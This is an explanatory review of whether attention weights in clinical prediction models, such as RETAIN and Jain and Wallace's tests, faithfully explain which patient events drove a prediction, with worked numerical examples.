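# Attention weights as explanations of clinical predictions: what highlighted events show and what they do not

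## How a clinical model produces highlighted events

Hospitals and researchers use computer models to estimate, from a patient's electronic record, how likely the patient is to die, return to hospital or develop a given disease. Many of these models are neural networks, which compute their outputs through a long series of arithmetic operations. Training adjusts the constants in those operations until the outputs for past patients fit the known outcomes. A clinical sequence model is a neural network that takes in a patient's events (diagnoses, drugs, laboratory values, notes) in time order and outputs a prediction.

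The model often outputs a single probability, which on its own gives a doctor little to check. Many clinical sequence models also contain an attention layer, which assigns each event an attention weight between 0 and 1. The weights for one patient sum to 1. Software can list or colour the most heavily weighted events next to the prediction, and the clinician sees these highlighted events as the reason for it. In *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare*, Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues (2021) found that attention layers were routinely used to predict heart failure, sepsis and death in intensive care, but they cautioned against reading a weight as an event's contribution to the prediction.

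### What the model receives

A hospital database stores a patient's record as rows in many tables, such as a dated diagnosis code, a drug order or a creatinine reading. Someone has to turn these rows into a sequence before a network can use them. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Early Prediction and Prognosis in Acute Kidney Injury Using a Biomarker-Aware Transformer*, represent each event by a code, an event type and a time. The event types are demographics, diagnoses, procedures, laboratory tests, medications and vital signs. They sort continuous measurements into bands, so the model receives a potassium reading as "potassium, band 5" rather than its exact value. Their example patient, a 62-year-old man, had 475 events in 13 days.

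*Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) describes a scheme called ETHOS, which draws events from 12 tables of MIMIC-IV, a public collection of de-identified hospital records. ETHOS converts each event into one or more tokens, the discrete units that a model takes as input. It replaces measurements with deciles, and timestamps with tokens for the time between events. The median patient history in the training data has 337 tokens, the mean is 1,269, and the longest has 221,352.

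Other input formats are coarser. The heart-failure model in *RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) represents a visit as a list of zeros and ones, with a one for every code that the visit contains. Kaji, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *An attention based deep learning model of clinical events*, lay out an intensive-care stay as a grid of up to 14 days by 225 variables and fill the gaps with each variable's median. Models can also take free text. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained models on hospital discharge summaries that averaged around 2,000 tokens.

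These choices limit what a highlight can show. *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the conversion determines which information is kept in the sequence and which relationships the model has to learn. Some schemes use one token for a laboratory test and another for its result. A large weight may then fall on a token that means only "ninth decile", which a clinician can't interpret without finding the test it belongs to. When missing values in a grid have been filled in, a heavily weighted cell may hold a value that nobody measured.

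### Soft attention, step by step

The model first looks up a learned vector (a list of numbers) for each event. An encoder then turns these vectors into a hidden state $h_t$ for each position $t$. Which events a hidden state reflects depends on the encoder. In the simplest kind, $h_t$ depends only on event $t$. A recurrent network processes events in order and carries information forward, so the hidden state for the fortieth event may also contain information about the third. In a transformer, which Xu and colleagues use for kidney injury, every hidden state can draw on every event in the stay.

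The attention layer works on these hidden states. Shickel and Rashidi (2020), in *Sequential Interpretability*, give the version that a sequence classifier needs. A learned vector $w$, the same for all patients, turns each hidden state into a score:

$$e_t = w \cdot h_t$$

The softmax function turns the scores into weights. It raises the constant $e \approx 2.718$ to the power of each score and divides by the total over all $T$ positions:

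$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(e_t)}{\sum_{i=1}^{T} \exp(e_i)}$$

The layer then passes on the weighted average of the hidden states, often under the name of context vector:

$$c = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t$$

Finally, the output layer uses learned constants $\theta$ and $b$ to compute the logit $z = \theta \cdot c + b$, a score that can be any number, and converts it into a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of one half.

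Models differ mainly in the scoring step. Some replace the single vector with a small neural network, and others compare each hidden state with a question or other context. The softmax and the average stay the same.

Because the model computes the weights with a softmax, the ratio between two weights depends only on the difference between their scores, so an event whose score is one point higher than another's gets 2.72 times the weight. Every weight is greater than zero, so a weight can't show whether an event pushed the risk up or down. The weights also sum to 1, so if one event is removed from the record and the other scores stay the same, every other weight rises. The size of a weight means little unless the reader knows the length of the record. In a record of 475 events, an equal share is about 0.002, and a weight of 0.05 is about 24 times that.

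Training adjusts $w$ together with every other constant in the network, solely to make the final prediction more accurate, and uses no labels for which events matter. This joint training is easy because soft attention blends all positions smoothly. Hard attention, which *Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) describes for image captions, samples one position at a time and needs a less direct training method. In both cases, "attention" is a metaphor for a numerical calculation.

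Attention came from machine translation. Earlier translation networks compressed a whole sentence into one fixed-length vector and translated from that, and their quality fell quickly as sentences got longer. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept a vector for every source word and computed a new weighted average of these vectors for each output word. With training sentences of up to 50 words, this raised the English-to-French score from 17.82 to 26.75 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. They also plotted the weights as a grid of grey squares. In the plot for a sentence containing "European Economic Area", the weight for the French word "zone" fell on "Area", the matching English word.

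The clinical highlight developed from that grid, but the grid can be checked against a known answer. Anyone who knows both languages can confirm that "zone" belongs with "Area", whereas there is no reference for which events a forecast of heart failure should rest on. The translation network also produced a separate set of weights for each output word, while a clinical classifier of the kind above produces one set for the whole prediction.

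### A worked example

Because the output layer is linear, the logit splits into one term per event:

$$z = b + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t (\theta \cdot h_t)$$

The quantity in brackets, the event's value for the output, is how far the logit would move if the event had all the attention weight. Each event adds its weight times its value to the sum.

In this example, a patient has three events: the excision of a skin lesion, a diagnosis of heart valve disease and a prescription for an anticoagulant. The events come from the case Choi and colleagues use to illustrate their heart-failure model, but the numbers here are invented. Each hidden state is assumed to depend only on its own event, and $b$ is set to zero.

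| Event | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin excision | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | 0.5 | 0.0450 |
| Heart valve disease | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | 3.0 | 0.7342 |
| Anticoagulant | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | −0.1 | −0.0665 |
| Total | | 11.107 | 1.000 | | 0.7127 |

The logit of 0.713 gives a probability of $1/(1+e^{-0.713})$, or 0.67. A display that ranks events by weight would show a 67% risk of heart failure and highlight the anticoagulant, which receives two thirds of the attention. However, nearly all of the logit comes from heart valve disease.

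### From weights to a display

In real displays, further choices change what a bright square means. Kaji and colleagues apply the softmax separately to each variable, over the days of the stay, so the weights for nitroglycerin sum to 1 across the fortnight, as do the weights for platelet count. A high weight for nitroglycerin shows that a day received more weight than the drug's other days, but it does not directly rank nitroglycerin against platelet count.

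*DeepSOFA*, a model that updates an intensive-care patient's risk of death every hour, assigns attention weights to the preceding hours. For one survivor, the weight became concentrated on the fifth hour after admission and stayed there. The researchers found falling creatinine, rising urine output and a better consciousness score in that hour's charts, and concluded that these had contributed to the prediction of survival. The weights showed only which hour was weighted heavily, and the researchers inferred which clinical changes in it mattered.

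Displaying a transformer's attention also requires choosing which weights to show. Transformers stack several attention layers, each with several parallel sets of weights, and most of these weights link events to one another inside the encoder. Xu and colleagues display a case by drawing an arrow between events for every weight above 0.001 and printing the number when it exceeds 0.02. The arrows come from the pretrained encoder. A separate layer, added later, pools the events to predict kidney injury, so the arrows show how the model relates events to each other before it pools them to compute the risk score. Xu and colleagues used a different method to score each concept's importance for the prediction.

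### Three claims in one highlight

A clinician who sees "anticoagulant" lit up beside "67% risk of heart failure" can take any of three claims from the screen:

1. The attention layer gave this event a large weight.
2. The prediction depended on this event.
3. This event contributed to the patient's illness.

The claim about the weight is true whenever the software works, because the weight is a number that the network computed. Anyone with access to the model can print it.

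A prediction depended on an event if the output would have been different had the event been absent or been something else. One can investigate this by changing the input and running the model again. The attention weight alone does not settle it, because the weight multiplies a hidden state, and the effect on the output depends on what that hidden state contains. The hidden state may contain little that the output layer uses. It may also contain information from other events, in which case the highlight marks one entry in the record while the useful signal came from another. In 2019, Jain and Wallace wrote that attention is usually presented with the unspoken assumption that heavily weighted inputs are responsible for the output, and that they knew of no formal test of this assumption.

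*Time-Aware and Power-Law Retention Gating Mechanisms in LSTMs*, a survey from August 2026, still makes this assumption when it describes one clinical model's attention-based weights as "showing exactly which past events and time intervals drove each prediction". In the same month, Wang, Song and Wang (2026) wrote in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* that attention weights are not importance scores and that clinical papers commonly confuse the two. Their example is an anaesthetist who sees a high weight on one moment of a brain-wave recording and infers that this moment produced the predicted depth of anaesthesia. *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* treats attention as an indicator of "model focus" and not as a direct measure of causal importance. That wording is safer, but it doesn't tell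 clinicians what they can conclude from the model's focus.

A claim that a highlighted event caused the patient's illness needs medical evidence, because a model can depend heavily on an event that did not cause it. For a patient who had a heart attack, Kaji and colleagues' display highlighted nitroglycerin, which doctors give to treat heart attacks and angina. For a patient with sepsis, it highlighted ranitidine, a stomach drug that severely ill patients often receive to prevent ulcers. Both drugs are good clues to what the doctors already thought was wrong, but neither is a plausible cause of the illness.

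Even careful researchers can mistake a change in a model's prediction for an effect on the patient. When Choi and colleagues added two heart medications to one patient's input, the predicted risk of heart failure fell from 0.2474 to 0.2165, and they took this to suggest that proper medication can help the patient reduce the risk. But both figures are one model's outputs for two versions of a record, so they don't measure what the drugs did.

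### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish between an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to humans, and its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They acknowledge that the field has no consistent formal account of what a network's reasoning process is. A narrower definition is enough for highlighted events. A highlight is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model's output depended on.

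Faithfulness therefore concerns whether the prediction depended on the event. Jacovi and Goldberg treat any heatmap as a claim that some parts of the input mattered more to the decision than others, and they want researchers to test it like any other claim. They extend this to models whose designers call them interpretable by construction, a description people have often applied to attention. Plausibility depends on both the display and its reader. A cardiologist will judge a highlighted anticoagulant by whether it fits a patient with a failing heart, so the judgment depends on medical beliefs about the illness. Plausibility does not show that those beliefs are correct for this patient, and it provides no information about the network.

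An explanation can improve people's decisions without reflecting how the system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People who use it will make better decisions because they learn to distrust answers that come with highlighted punctuation, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the system arrived at its answers. A clinical counterpart would highlight well-known risk factors beside correct predictions and billing codes beside wrong ones. Doctors might well make better decisions with it, and it would then do well in a trial that measured only those decisions.

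An explanation with high plausibility and low faithfulness is dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model made the prediction. A doctor is in the same position if the highlighted events look sensible but the prediction rests on something else, such as which ward ordered a test. The highlights then remove doubt that might have led the doctor to catch the error.

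Expert approval cannot establish that an explanation is faithful to the network. If people could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the network, they would not need the explanation. A faithful explanation of a mistaken prediction should also look odd to a specialist. Xu and colleagues report that the attention patterns of their kidney model highlighted clinically meaningful relationships, which is evidence that the patterns are plausible, but not that they are faithful. Plausibility is still useful. Jin and colleagues cite a survey in which intensive-care and emergency clinicians wanted explanations mainly to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues, and an explanation that contradicts medical knowledge would not help them do that. But a strange-looking highlight can expose a fault in the model only if the highlight is faithful.

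Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Jin and colleagues note that an explanation that matched the model on every possible input could be no simpler than the model itself. Any simpler explanation leaves something out, which is why Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a determined critic can always find a case where a given method fails. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular group of inputs. By that standard, attention highlights could be good enough for one hospital's model but not another's, or for patients with a dozen events but not those with thousands.

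## The view that attention shows which events the model used

Researchers who present attention weights as explanations point out that the network uses these weights to compute every prediction. The output layer receives only the weighted average, and an event with a weight near zero adds almost nothing to it. Many other methods instead explain a network from the outside. LIME, for example, fits a simple model to the network's outputs around one prediction, and that model can be wrong about the network.

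Displaying the weights also requires no second model or further runs, because the software has already computed them by the time it outputs a probability. The weights differ from patient to patient, whereas a logistic regression, the usual statistical model behind medical risk scores, applies the same coefficients to everyone. In *Interpretable clinical prediction via attention-based neural network*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020) predicted which heart-failure patients would return to hospital within a year. For two patients they describe in detail, the largest weight fell on NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain. The second largest fell on sodium for one patient and systolic blood pressure for the other, which Chen and colleagues took to mean that the two had different personal risk factors.

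This view faces an obvious difficulty when the hidden state for one visit also carries information from earlier visits, because nobody can then attribute its weight to a single event. The best reply is to design the network so that the vectors it weights don't mix information across visits, and then calculate each event's contribution to the output, as Choi and colleagues did with RETAIN, a model they published in 2016.

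### How RETAIN computes a prediction

Choi and colleagues wanted a model that was as accurate as a recurrent network but could be interpreted. Decision rules, comparisons with similar patients and lists of risk factors are easy to follow but usually work from totals that discard the order of events. In their model, RETAIN, a simple component represents what happened at each visit, and two recurrent networks set how much each visit, and each part of its representation, should count. For a patient with $T$ visits, the calculation has five steps.

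1. Linear embedding. Every medical code $k$ has a learned vector $E_k$. The model adds up the vectors of the codes recorded at visit $t$, where $x_{t,k}$ is 1 if the visit contains code $k$ and 0 if it doesn't:

$$v_t = \sum_k x_{t,k} E_k$$

2. Visit weights. A recurrent network processes the visits from the latest to the earliest and produces a score for each. A softmax turns the scores into the weights $\alpha_t$.

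3. Variable weights. A second recurrent network, which also runs backwards, produces a list $\beta_t$ for each visit. It holds one number between −1 and 1 for every coordinate of $v_t$.

4. Context vector. The model multiplies each visit's vector by both kinds of weight and adds up the results. The symbol $\odot$ stands for multiplication coordinate by coordinate:

$$c = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t (\beta_t \odot v_t)$$

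5. Prediction. The output layer computes the logit $z = \theta \cdot c + b$ and converts it into a probability.

Choi and colleagues describe RETAIN's design as a reversal of the usual attention design. In translation networks, a recurrent network encodes the words, which mixes their vectors, and a smaller network computes the weights. Choi and colleagues moved the recurrence from the embeddings to the networks that generate the weights, so that each visit's vector would contain only the codes from that visit. The order of visits can therefore affect the prediction only through $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

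They ran those networks backwards partly to imitate a doctor who starts with the latest visit and works back, and partly so that the networks could rescore old visits as the record grew. A network that runs forwards would give the first visit the same score at every prediction, however much had happened to the patient since.

### The contribution of a single code

The variable weights in step 3 apply to coordinates of the embedding, which have no medical meaning, so a display of $\beta$ would be useless to a clinician. The visit weights are readable, but a visit can contain dozens of codes. Choi and colleagues accordingly wrote that $\alpha$ alone tells a reader which visit was influential but not why. To get down to individual codes, they substituted the embedding into the logit:

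$$z = b + \theta \cdot \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t \left(\beta_t \odot \sum_k x_{t,k} E_k\right)$$

Every operation in this expression is a multiplication or a sum, so the terms can be regrouped by code:

$$z = b + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_k \alpha_t \, \theta \cdot (\beta_t \odot E_k) \, x_{t,k}$$

The contribution of code $k$ at visit $t$ is its term in the double sum:

$$\omega_{t,k} = \alpha_t \, \theta \cdot (\beta_t \odot E_k) \, x_{t,k}$$

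For a recorded code, $x_{t,k}$ is 1, so the contribution equals the coefficient, while for a laboratory value it is the coefficient multiplied by the measurement.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the formula. A patient has a skin lesion removed at one visit. At the next, doctors record heart valve disease and prescribe an anticoagulant. The bias $b$ is −2.5.

| Code | Visit weight $\alpha_t$ | $\theta \cdot (\beta_t \odot E_k)$ | Contribution |
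|---|---|---|---|
| Skin excision | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| Heart valve disease | 0.8 | 2.45 | 1.960 |
| Anticoagulant | 0.8 | −0.23 | −0.184 |
| Sum | | | 1.816 |

The logit is 1.816 − 2.5 = −0.684, a probability of 0.34. The two codes from the second visit share a weight of 0.8, so a display of visit weights would highlight them equally. Their contributions to the logit have opposite signs, with the valve disease raising the predicted risk and the anticoagulant lowering it slightly. In effect, RETAIN is a logistic regression in which two recurrent networks compute the coefficients separately for each patient. No one holding this view has offered more than this exact, code-by-code account of the logit from a model that still uses the order of events.

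The account is exact as long as $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay fixed, and Choi and colleagues state that their formula fixes them "as the attention of doctors". However, both networks would compute new weights if somebody deleted a code and ran the model again.

### RETAIN's accuracy and its one patient

Choi and colleagues tested the model on records from Sutter Health, a Californian health system. They selected 3,884 patients with a new diagnosis of heart failure and 28,903 similar patients without one. Every model received the diagnoses, drugs and procedures from the 18 months before the diagnosis date. The team scored each model by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen patient who developed heart failure above a randomly chosen patient who didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

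| Model | Form of the record | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Code counts | 0.7900 |
| Feed-forward network | Code counts | 0.8256 |
| Recurrent network, no attention | Visits in order | 0.8706 |
| Recurrent network, visit weights from a small network | Visits in order | 0.8624 |
| Recurrent network, visit weights from a backward recurrent network | Visits in order | 0.8717 |
| RETAIN | Visits in order | 0.8705 |

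RETAIN matched the plain recurrent network. The differences among the last four models are about the size of the statistical error, 0.008 for each. So the readable design did not reduce accuracy on this task, which is evidence against an unavoidable trade-off between readability and accuracy. The large gap between RETAIN and logistic regression is weaker evidence about attention, because a feed-forward network using the same code counts closed almost half of it, and the plain recurrent network closed the rest without an attention layer.

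The claim that attention provides explanations without extra computation is also largely true. RETAIN processed the whole test set in 0.63 seconds, compared with 0.57 for the plain recurrent network. It took longer to train because it needed about 30 passes through the data instead of 10, at nearly the same time per pass. The accuracy result does not hold for every task. *Attention-based neural networks for clinical prediction modelling on electronic health records*, a 2023 comparison, concluded that networks with attention can beat strong baselines but that the outcome depends on the problem.

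Choi and colleagues gave much less evidence on interpretability. They chose one patient with heart failure from the test set and plotted how much each code contributed over time. The patient had a history of skin disorders, followed by an irregular heartbeat, heart valve disease and narrowed coronary arteries. The skin codes contributed little and the recent heart codes contributed a lot, as a cardiologist would expect.

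Choi and colleagues then altered the record in two ways and ran the model again. Reversing the order of the visits lowered the predicted risk from 24.7% to 9.0%. RETAIN's embeddings don't depend on visit order, so the entire drop must have come through the weights. This is good evidence that the weights affect the model's prediction, at least for this patient. The second alteration added two heart drugs to the record. Choi and colleagues drew an inference about treatment from the result, but the model's output can't support it. No clinician rated the explanations, and a single case can't show how often the contributions would mislead.

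Readers accepted the idea with fewer reservations. The 2020 paper *An interpretable risk prediction model for healthcare with pattern attention* calls RETAIN the first work able to interpret why a model makes particular predictions.

### Weights placed directly on the measurements

RETAIN needs a formula to get from its weights to individual codes. Kaji and colleagues thought that clinicians would be better served by weights they could read straight off, and they put the attention layer first, before any embedding. For each variable $k$, such as platelet count, the layer takes the vector $x_k$ of its daily values and computes

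$$a_k = \mathrm{softmax}(W_k x_k), \qquad y_k = a_k \odot x_k$$

The weighted values $y_k$ then go into a recurrent network with 256 units. For each day, the network predicts sepsis, heart attack or treatment with the antibiotic vancomycin. Each weight therefore belongs to a specific variable on a specific day. The data were 56,841 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III.

When the models had data only from earlier days, the AUC was 0.876 for sepsis, 0.823 for heart attack and 0.833 for vancomycin. Despite its AUC, the heart-attack model was correct in only 2% of its next-day alarms at the standard threshold, so anyone using the highlights would mostly have been reading explanations of false alarms.

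Kaji and colleagues wrote that their attention maps showed when input variables "most influenced predictions". They supported this by going through the highlights and finding a clinical reason for each. The heart-attack, sepsis and vancomycin models all gave heavy weight to the day's highest haematocrit, the share of blood made up of red cells. For the sepsis and vancomycin models, they suggested this was because patients treated for sepsis receive fluids that dilute the blood. The heart-attack model gave little weight to age and cardiac history, and they suggested this was because its training set contained only patients who'd had a heart attack. These explanations are sensible, but a knowledgeable doctor can find a reason why most variables in an intensive-care chart would be highlighted, or why they wouldn't be, so the exercise could hardly have produced evidence against the maps.

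The design also has a weakness, which is that the weights cannot affect average values. Kaji and colleagues rescaled every variable to have an average of zero, so if a day's platelet count is average, it enters the layer as zero and remains zero when multiplied by any weight.

They also acknowledged other limits, including that the weights don't show whether an input raised or lowered the predicted risk. More seriously, the most heavily weighted inputs often recorded what doctors had already decided, as when antibiotics predicted sepsis. They wrote that a tool based on such inputs would show clinicians their own earlier assessments. This criticism depends on the highlights correctly showing which inputs the model used. It is also one of the better arguments for having highlights, because accurate ones would let a hospital find this fault before relying on the predictions.

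Chen and colleagues used nearly the same layer on 736 heart-failure patients, but their model takes a single list of 105 features per patient rather than a sequence of events. Their softmax runs across the features, so a larger weight on sodium leaves less for the others, such as blood pressure. They went further than Kaji and colleagues by equating a feature's weight with its contribution, which they said could help doctors choose treatments for individual patients. To check this, they compared the ten features that most often ranked high with the ten largest coefficients of a logistic regression. Three features appeared on both lists. Two random lists of ten would share about one, so the overlap is greater than expected by chance, but the lists mostly differ. The two models' AUCs, 0.691 and 0.684, are too close to show which list is more reliable.

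In both designs, the weighted values pass through further layers before they reach the output. Those layers can amplify one input and suppress another, and the attention weights don't reflect this. Rosnati and Fortuin (2021), in *MGP-AttTCN*, avoided this problem in a sepsis model. They objected to attention over mixed hidden states and thought even RETAIN was harder to interpret because of its embeddings. In their model, the weights multiply the patient's values directly, and the products are added into a score for sepsis and a score against it. Each value's contribution is the product of the weight for the hour, the weight for the variable at that hour, and the value itself.

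Five hours before the onset of sepsis, their model reached an AUC of 0.660, against 0.635 for the best earlier model, which was harder to interpret. The weights on variables improved accuracy. But when they tested the model on the sepsis labels they considered more realistic, removing the weights on hours barely changed its accuracy. They kept the weights on hours to help explain the predictions, though it is odd to look for the reasons behind predictions in weights that made so little difference to accuracy.

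To check the explanations, Rosnati and Fortuin showed one patient's figure to one clinician, who found it plausible. In the figure, a fast heart rate counted towards sepsis and a short clotting time counted against it. A statistical component of the model had estimated the short clotting times from the patient's other results, and nobody had measured them.

### Highlights in a full hospital chart

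In *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records*, Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues (2018) at Google and three university medical centres used the whole chart, including doctors' notes where available, for 216,221 hospital stays at two centres. A day after admission, their system predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.95 at one centre and 0.93 at the other. A conventional score based on 28 factors reached 0.85 and 0.86 and raised about twice as many false alarms.

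The example patient was a woman with metastatic breast cancer whose record held 175,639 data points. A day after admission, the system estimated her risk of death at 19.9%, while the conventional score estimated it at 9.3%. She died ten days after admission. In the published figure, red highlights mark fluid and infection around the lungs in the notes, her antibiotics, a nurse's assessment that she was at high risk of pressure sores, and the word "pleurx", the trade name of a small chest tube. Nobody can read 175,639 entries before deciding how to treat a patient. If the highlights are right, they reduce the chart to a few lines that a doctor can verify, which is the practical appeal of the approach. Rajkomar and colleagues wrote that a clinician could use the highlights to judge whether a prediction was based on credible facts, and stressed that nobody had picked them by hand.

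However, the highlights came from different models than the system whose accuracy the paper reports. That system combined a recurrent network, an attention network and a set of simple decision rules based on time. For the figure, Rajkomar and colleagues trained a separate attention network on each type of data, such as notes or nursing charts. They explain that this is a common way to deal with repetition, since a drug order may also appear in a note. The picture is clearer as a result, but each network had to make its prediction from one part of the chart. A network that has only the notes can use only evidence from the notes, even if the full system relied mainly on laboratory results. The red text shows what was useful to these separate networks, and the figure contains no evidence on whether it also mattered to the combined system.

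Rajkomar and colleagues called the case a proof of concept and asked for more research on whether it would hold for other predictions and help clinicians. They were less cautious in the abstract, where they wrote that neural networks "can be used to identify relevant information from the patient's chart".

### Clinical papers since 2024

Clinical researchers still present weights as influence, and some have dropped the parts of RETAIN that made its explanations exact. In *TA-RNN*, Al Olaimat and Bozdag (2024) predict which people with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's disease. Like RETAIN, their model has a weight for each visit and a set of weights within each visit. But it passes the context vector and the patient's demographic data through another, nonlinear layer, so the logit no longer splits into one term per feature and RETAIN's formula doesn't apply. Al Olaimat and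 Bozdag read the weights themselves as influence, and multiply the visit weight by the feature weight when they want a single figure.

For most people with six recorded visits, the model gave the most weight to the fifth and sixth. Among the features, it gave the most weight to four standard assessments of memory and daily functioning. Al Olaimat and Bozdag offer two checks on these weights. Earlier studies had found the same assessments important, and one patient, whose illness the model predicted correctly, showed the same pattern. They also trained a version without the attention weights. On a measure that penalises missed cases, it scored 0.852, 0.855, 0.869 and 0.905 for two, three, five and six visits. The version with attention scored 0.851, 0.858, 0.870 and 0.901. As with RETAIN, the weights did not harm accuracy, but the model predicted about as well without them.

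Researchers have also interpreted attention this way in large language models. In *Enhanced language models for predicting and understanding HIV care disengagement*, Wei, Shao and colleagues (2026) adapted Llama 3.1, an openly available language model from Meta, to predict which patients in Tanzania would drop out of HIV treatment. They converted clinic records into text and had the model write a summary of each patient's history. The best version predicted dropout with an AUC of 0.77 in the region where they trained it and 0.71 in another.

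Wei and colleagues define attention scores as the relative importance of each token for the output. In the version that used only summaries, the highest scores went to sex, age, gaps in follow-up care, delayed and missed appointments, and adherence to treatment. They concluded that these factors were the most critical for the predictions. But their instructions for writing the summaries had suggested the last three as topics, so the summaries were likely to mention them whatever the patient's history. In the version that used both the summary and the detailed record, the summary as a whole had the highest score, which doesn't identify any event.

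The paper compares the attention scores with the feature rankings of a conventional model, which relied more on age and the number of pills. It reports no test of whether the highly scored words changed the predictions. Two HIV physicians evaluated the model on 20 records, but they judged its written reasons, not its attention scores.

Xu and colleagues write that an attention figure from their October 2026 kidney-injury transformer shows which earlier events the model "relied on most" when tracking each biomarker for one patient. For bicarbonate on the first day shown, these were events related to bicarbonate, chloride and the anion gap, a value doctors calculate from blood salts. But the weights come from the pretrained network, which had learned to fill in hidden events and spot altered ones but not yet to predict kidney injury, so the figure can't show why the model later gave a patient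 a high risk.

Xu and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the kidney-injury prediction. This method scores each input by adding up how sensitive the output is to it along a path from a reference input to the real one. Creatinine, blood urea nitrogen, estimated kidney filtration and diastolic blood pressure were among the highest-scoring inputs. Xu and colleagues describe the two analyses as consistent and conclude that the model bases its predictions on clinically interpretable features. Only the integrated gradients bear directly on that conclusion, because the other analysis doesn't measure anything about the kidney-injury prediction. Among their limitations, they call both kinds of result "useful but indirect evidence of model behavior".

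## The view that attention weights do not explain predictions

Jain and Wallace listed RETAIN among the models whose designers had claimed that attention made them interpretable, and admitted that one of the two of them had made a similar claim. In 2019 they worked out what ought to be true if attention weights are faithful explanations, and then checked whether it was. Their argument runs as follows:

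1. If attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each input mattered to it.
2. If they explain it, a different set of weights should produce a different prediction. Where it doesn't, the different set is an equally good explanation.
3. In recurrent networks with a standard attention layer, neither condition holds consistently.
4. So the weights in these networks do not explain predictions, and nobody should highlight heavily weighted words as responsible for the output.

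The argument is valid, so the dispute is about its premises. The first premise is only as reliable as the other measures, which Jain and Wallace decline to treat as ground truth. The second assumes that a prediction can have only one good explanation, but Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, reply that an explanation need not be unique.

Jain and Wallace open with a film review that their network scored as negative, with an output of 0.01. A large weight fell on the word "waste", which looks like a sensible reason for the score. When they substituted weights that favoured the word "was", the output stayed at 0.01. Someone who saw only the second set of weights would conclude that "was" had produced the negative score.

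### Three procedures

All three procedures use a trained network without changing its learned parameters. The main network was recurrent and processed the text in both directions, so the hidden state at each word could carry information from any other word. For comparison, Jain and Wallace also trained networks with a projection encoder, which computes each hidden state from one word only.

**Rank correlation.** The gradient for a word is the rate at which the output changes when the word's input changes slightly. Jain and Wallace computed it for every word while holding the attention weights fixed, and compared the ranking of words by gradient with their ranking by attention. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation,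 and 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs. Jain and Wallace repeated the comparison with leave-one-out scores, which measure how far the output moves when a single word is deleted.

**Random permutation.** They kept the hidden states, shuffled the weights among the words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. If one word with a weight of 0.6 accounts for a prediction, moving that weight to a random word should usually change the prediction.

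**Adversarial search.** Shuffling is blind, so Jain and Wallace also searched for counterfactual weights $\tilde{\alpha}$ as different as possible from the learned weights $\alpha$ that left the output $p$ almost where it was:

$$\text{maximise } \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde{\alpha}, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |p(\tilde{\alpha}) - p(\alpha)| \le 0.01$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures the distance between two sets of weights. It is 0 when they are identical and at most about 0.69, when they put all their weight on different words. The search adjusts several sets of weights at once in small steps, with a heavy penalty for moving the output beyond the limit. Jain and Wallace reported the set farthest from the original weights that met the limit.

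### Diabetes and anaemia

Two of the tasks used discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. In one, the network had to recognise whether the hospital had coded the patient as diabetic. In the other, all the patients had anaemia and the network had to tell the chronic form from the acute one. The average values of τ between attention and the other measures were:

| Task and class | Recurrent encoder, gradient | Recurrent encoder, leave-one-out | Projection encoder, gradient |
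|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, no code | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Diabetes, code | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Anaemia, acute | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Anaemia, chronic | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.81 |

With the recurrent encoder, attention and gradients ranked roughly 70% of word pairs in the same order. The correlation was statistically significant in every summary, which Jain and Wallace attribute to the summaries' length. A text of 2,000 words contains two million pairs, enough to detect even a weak relation. The correlation was modest but always present on these two clinical tasks, whereas their abstract describes attention weights as "frequently uncorrelated" with gradient-based importance.

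It is hard to say how much this counts against highlights, because τ mostly measures how attention and gradients order words that no display would show. If a display highlights ten words out of 2,000, only about 1% of the pairs in τ contain any of the ten. The two measures could agree perfectly on the top ten and still have a τ of 0.4. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that unimportant words may add noise, that agreement could be strong among the top few, and that how high the correlation ought to be is subjective. In their defence, gradients and leave-one-out scores also rank these unimportant words, yet they generally agreed with each other better than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 on average.

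The counterfactual procedures avoid this difficulty because they measure the output directly. Across the language tasks, Jain and Wallace found many texts in which one word had a large weight but shuffling the weights barely changed the prediction. The adversarial search often produced weights nearly as far as possible from the learned ones.

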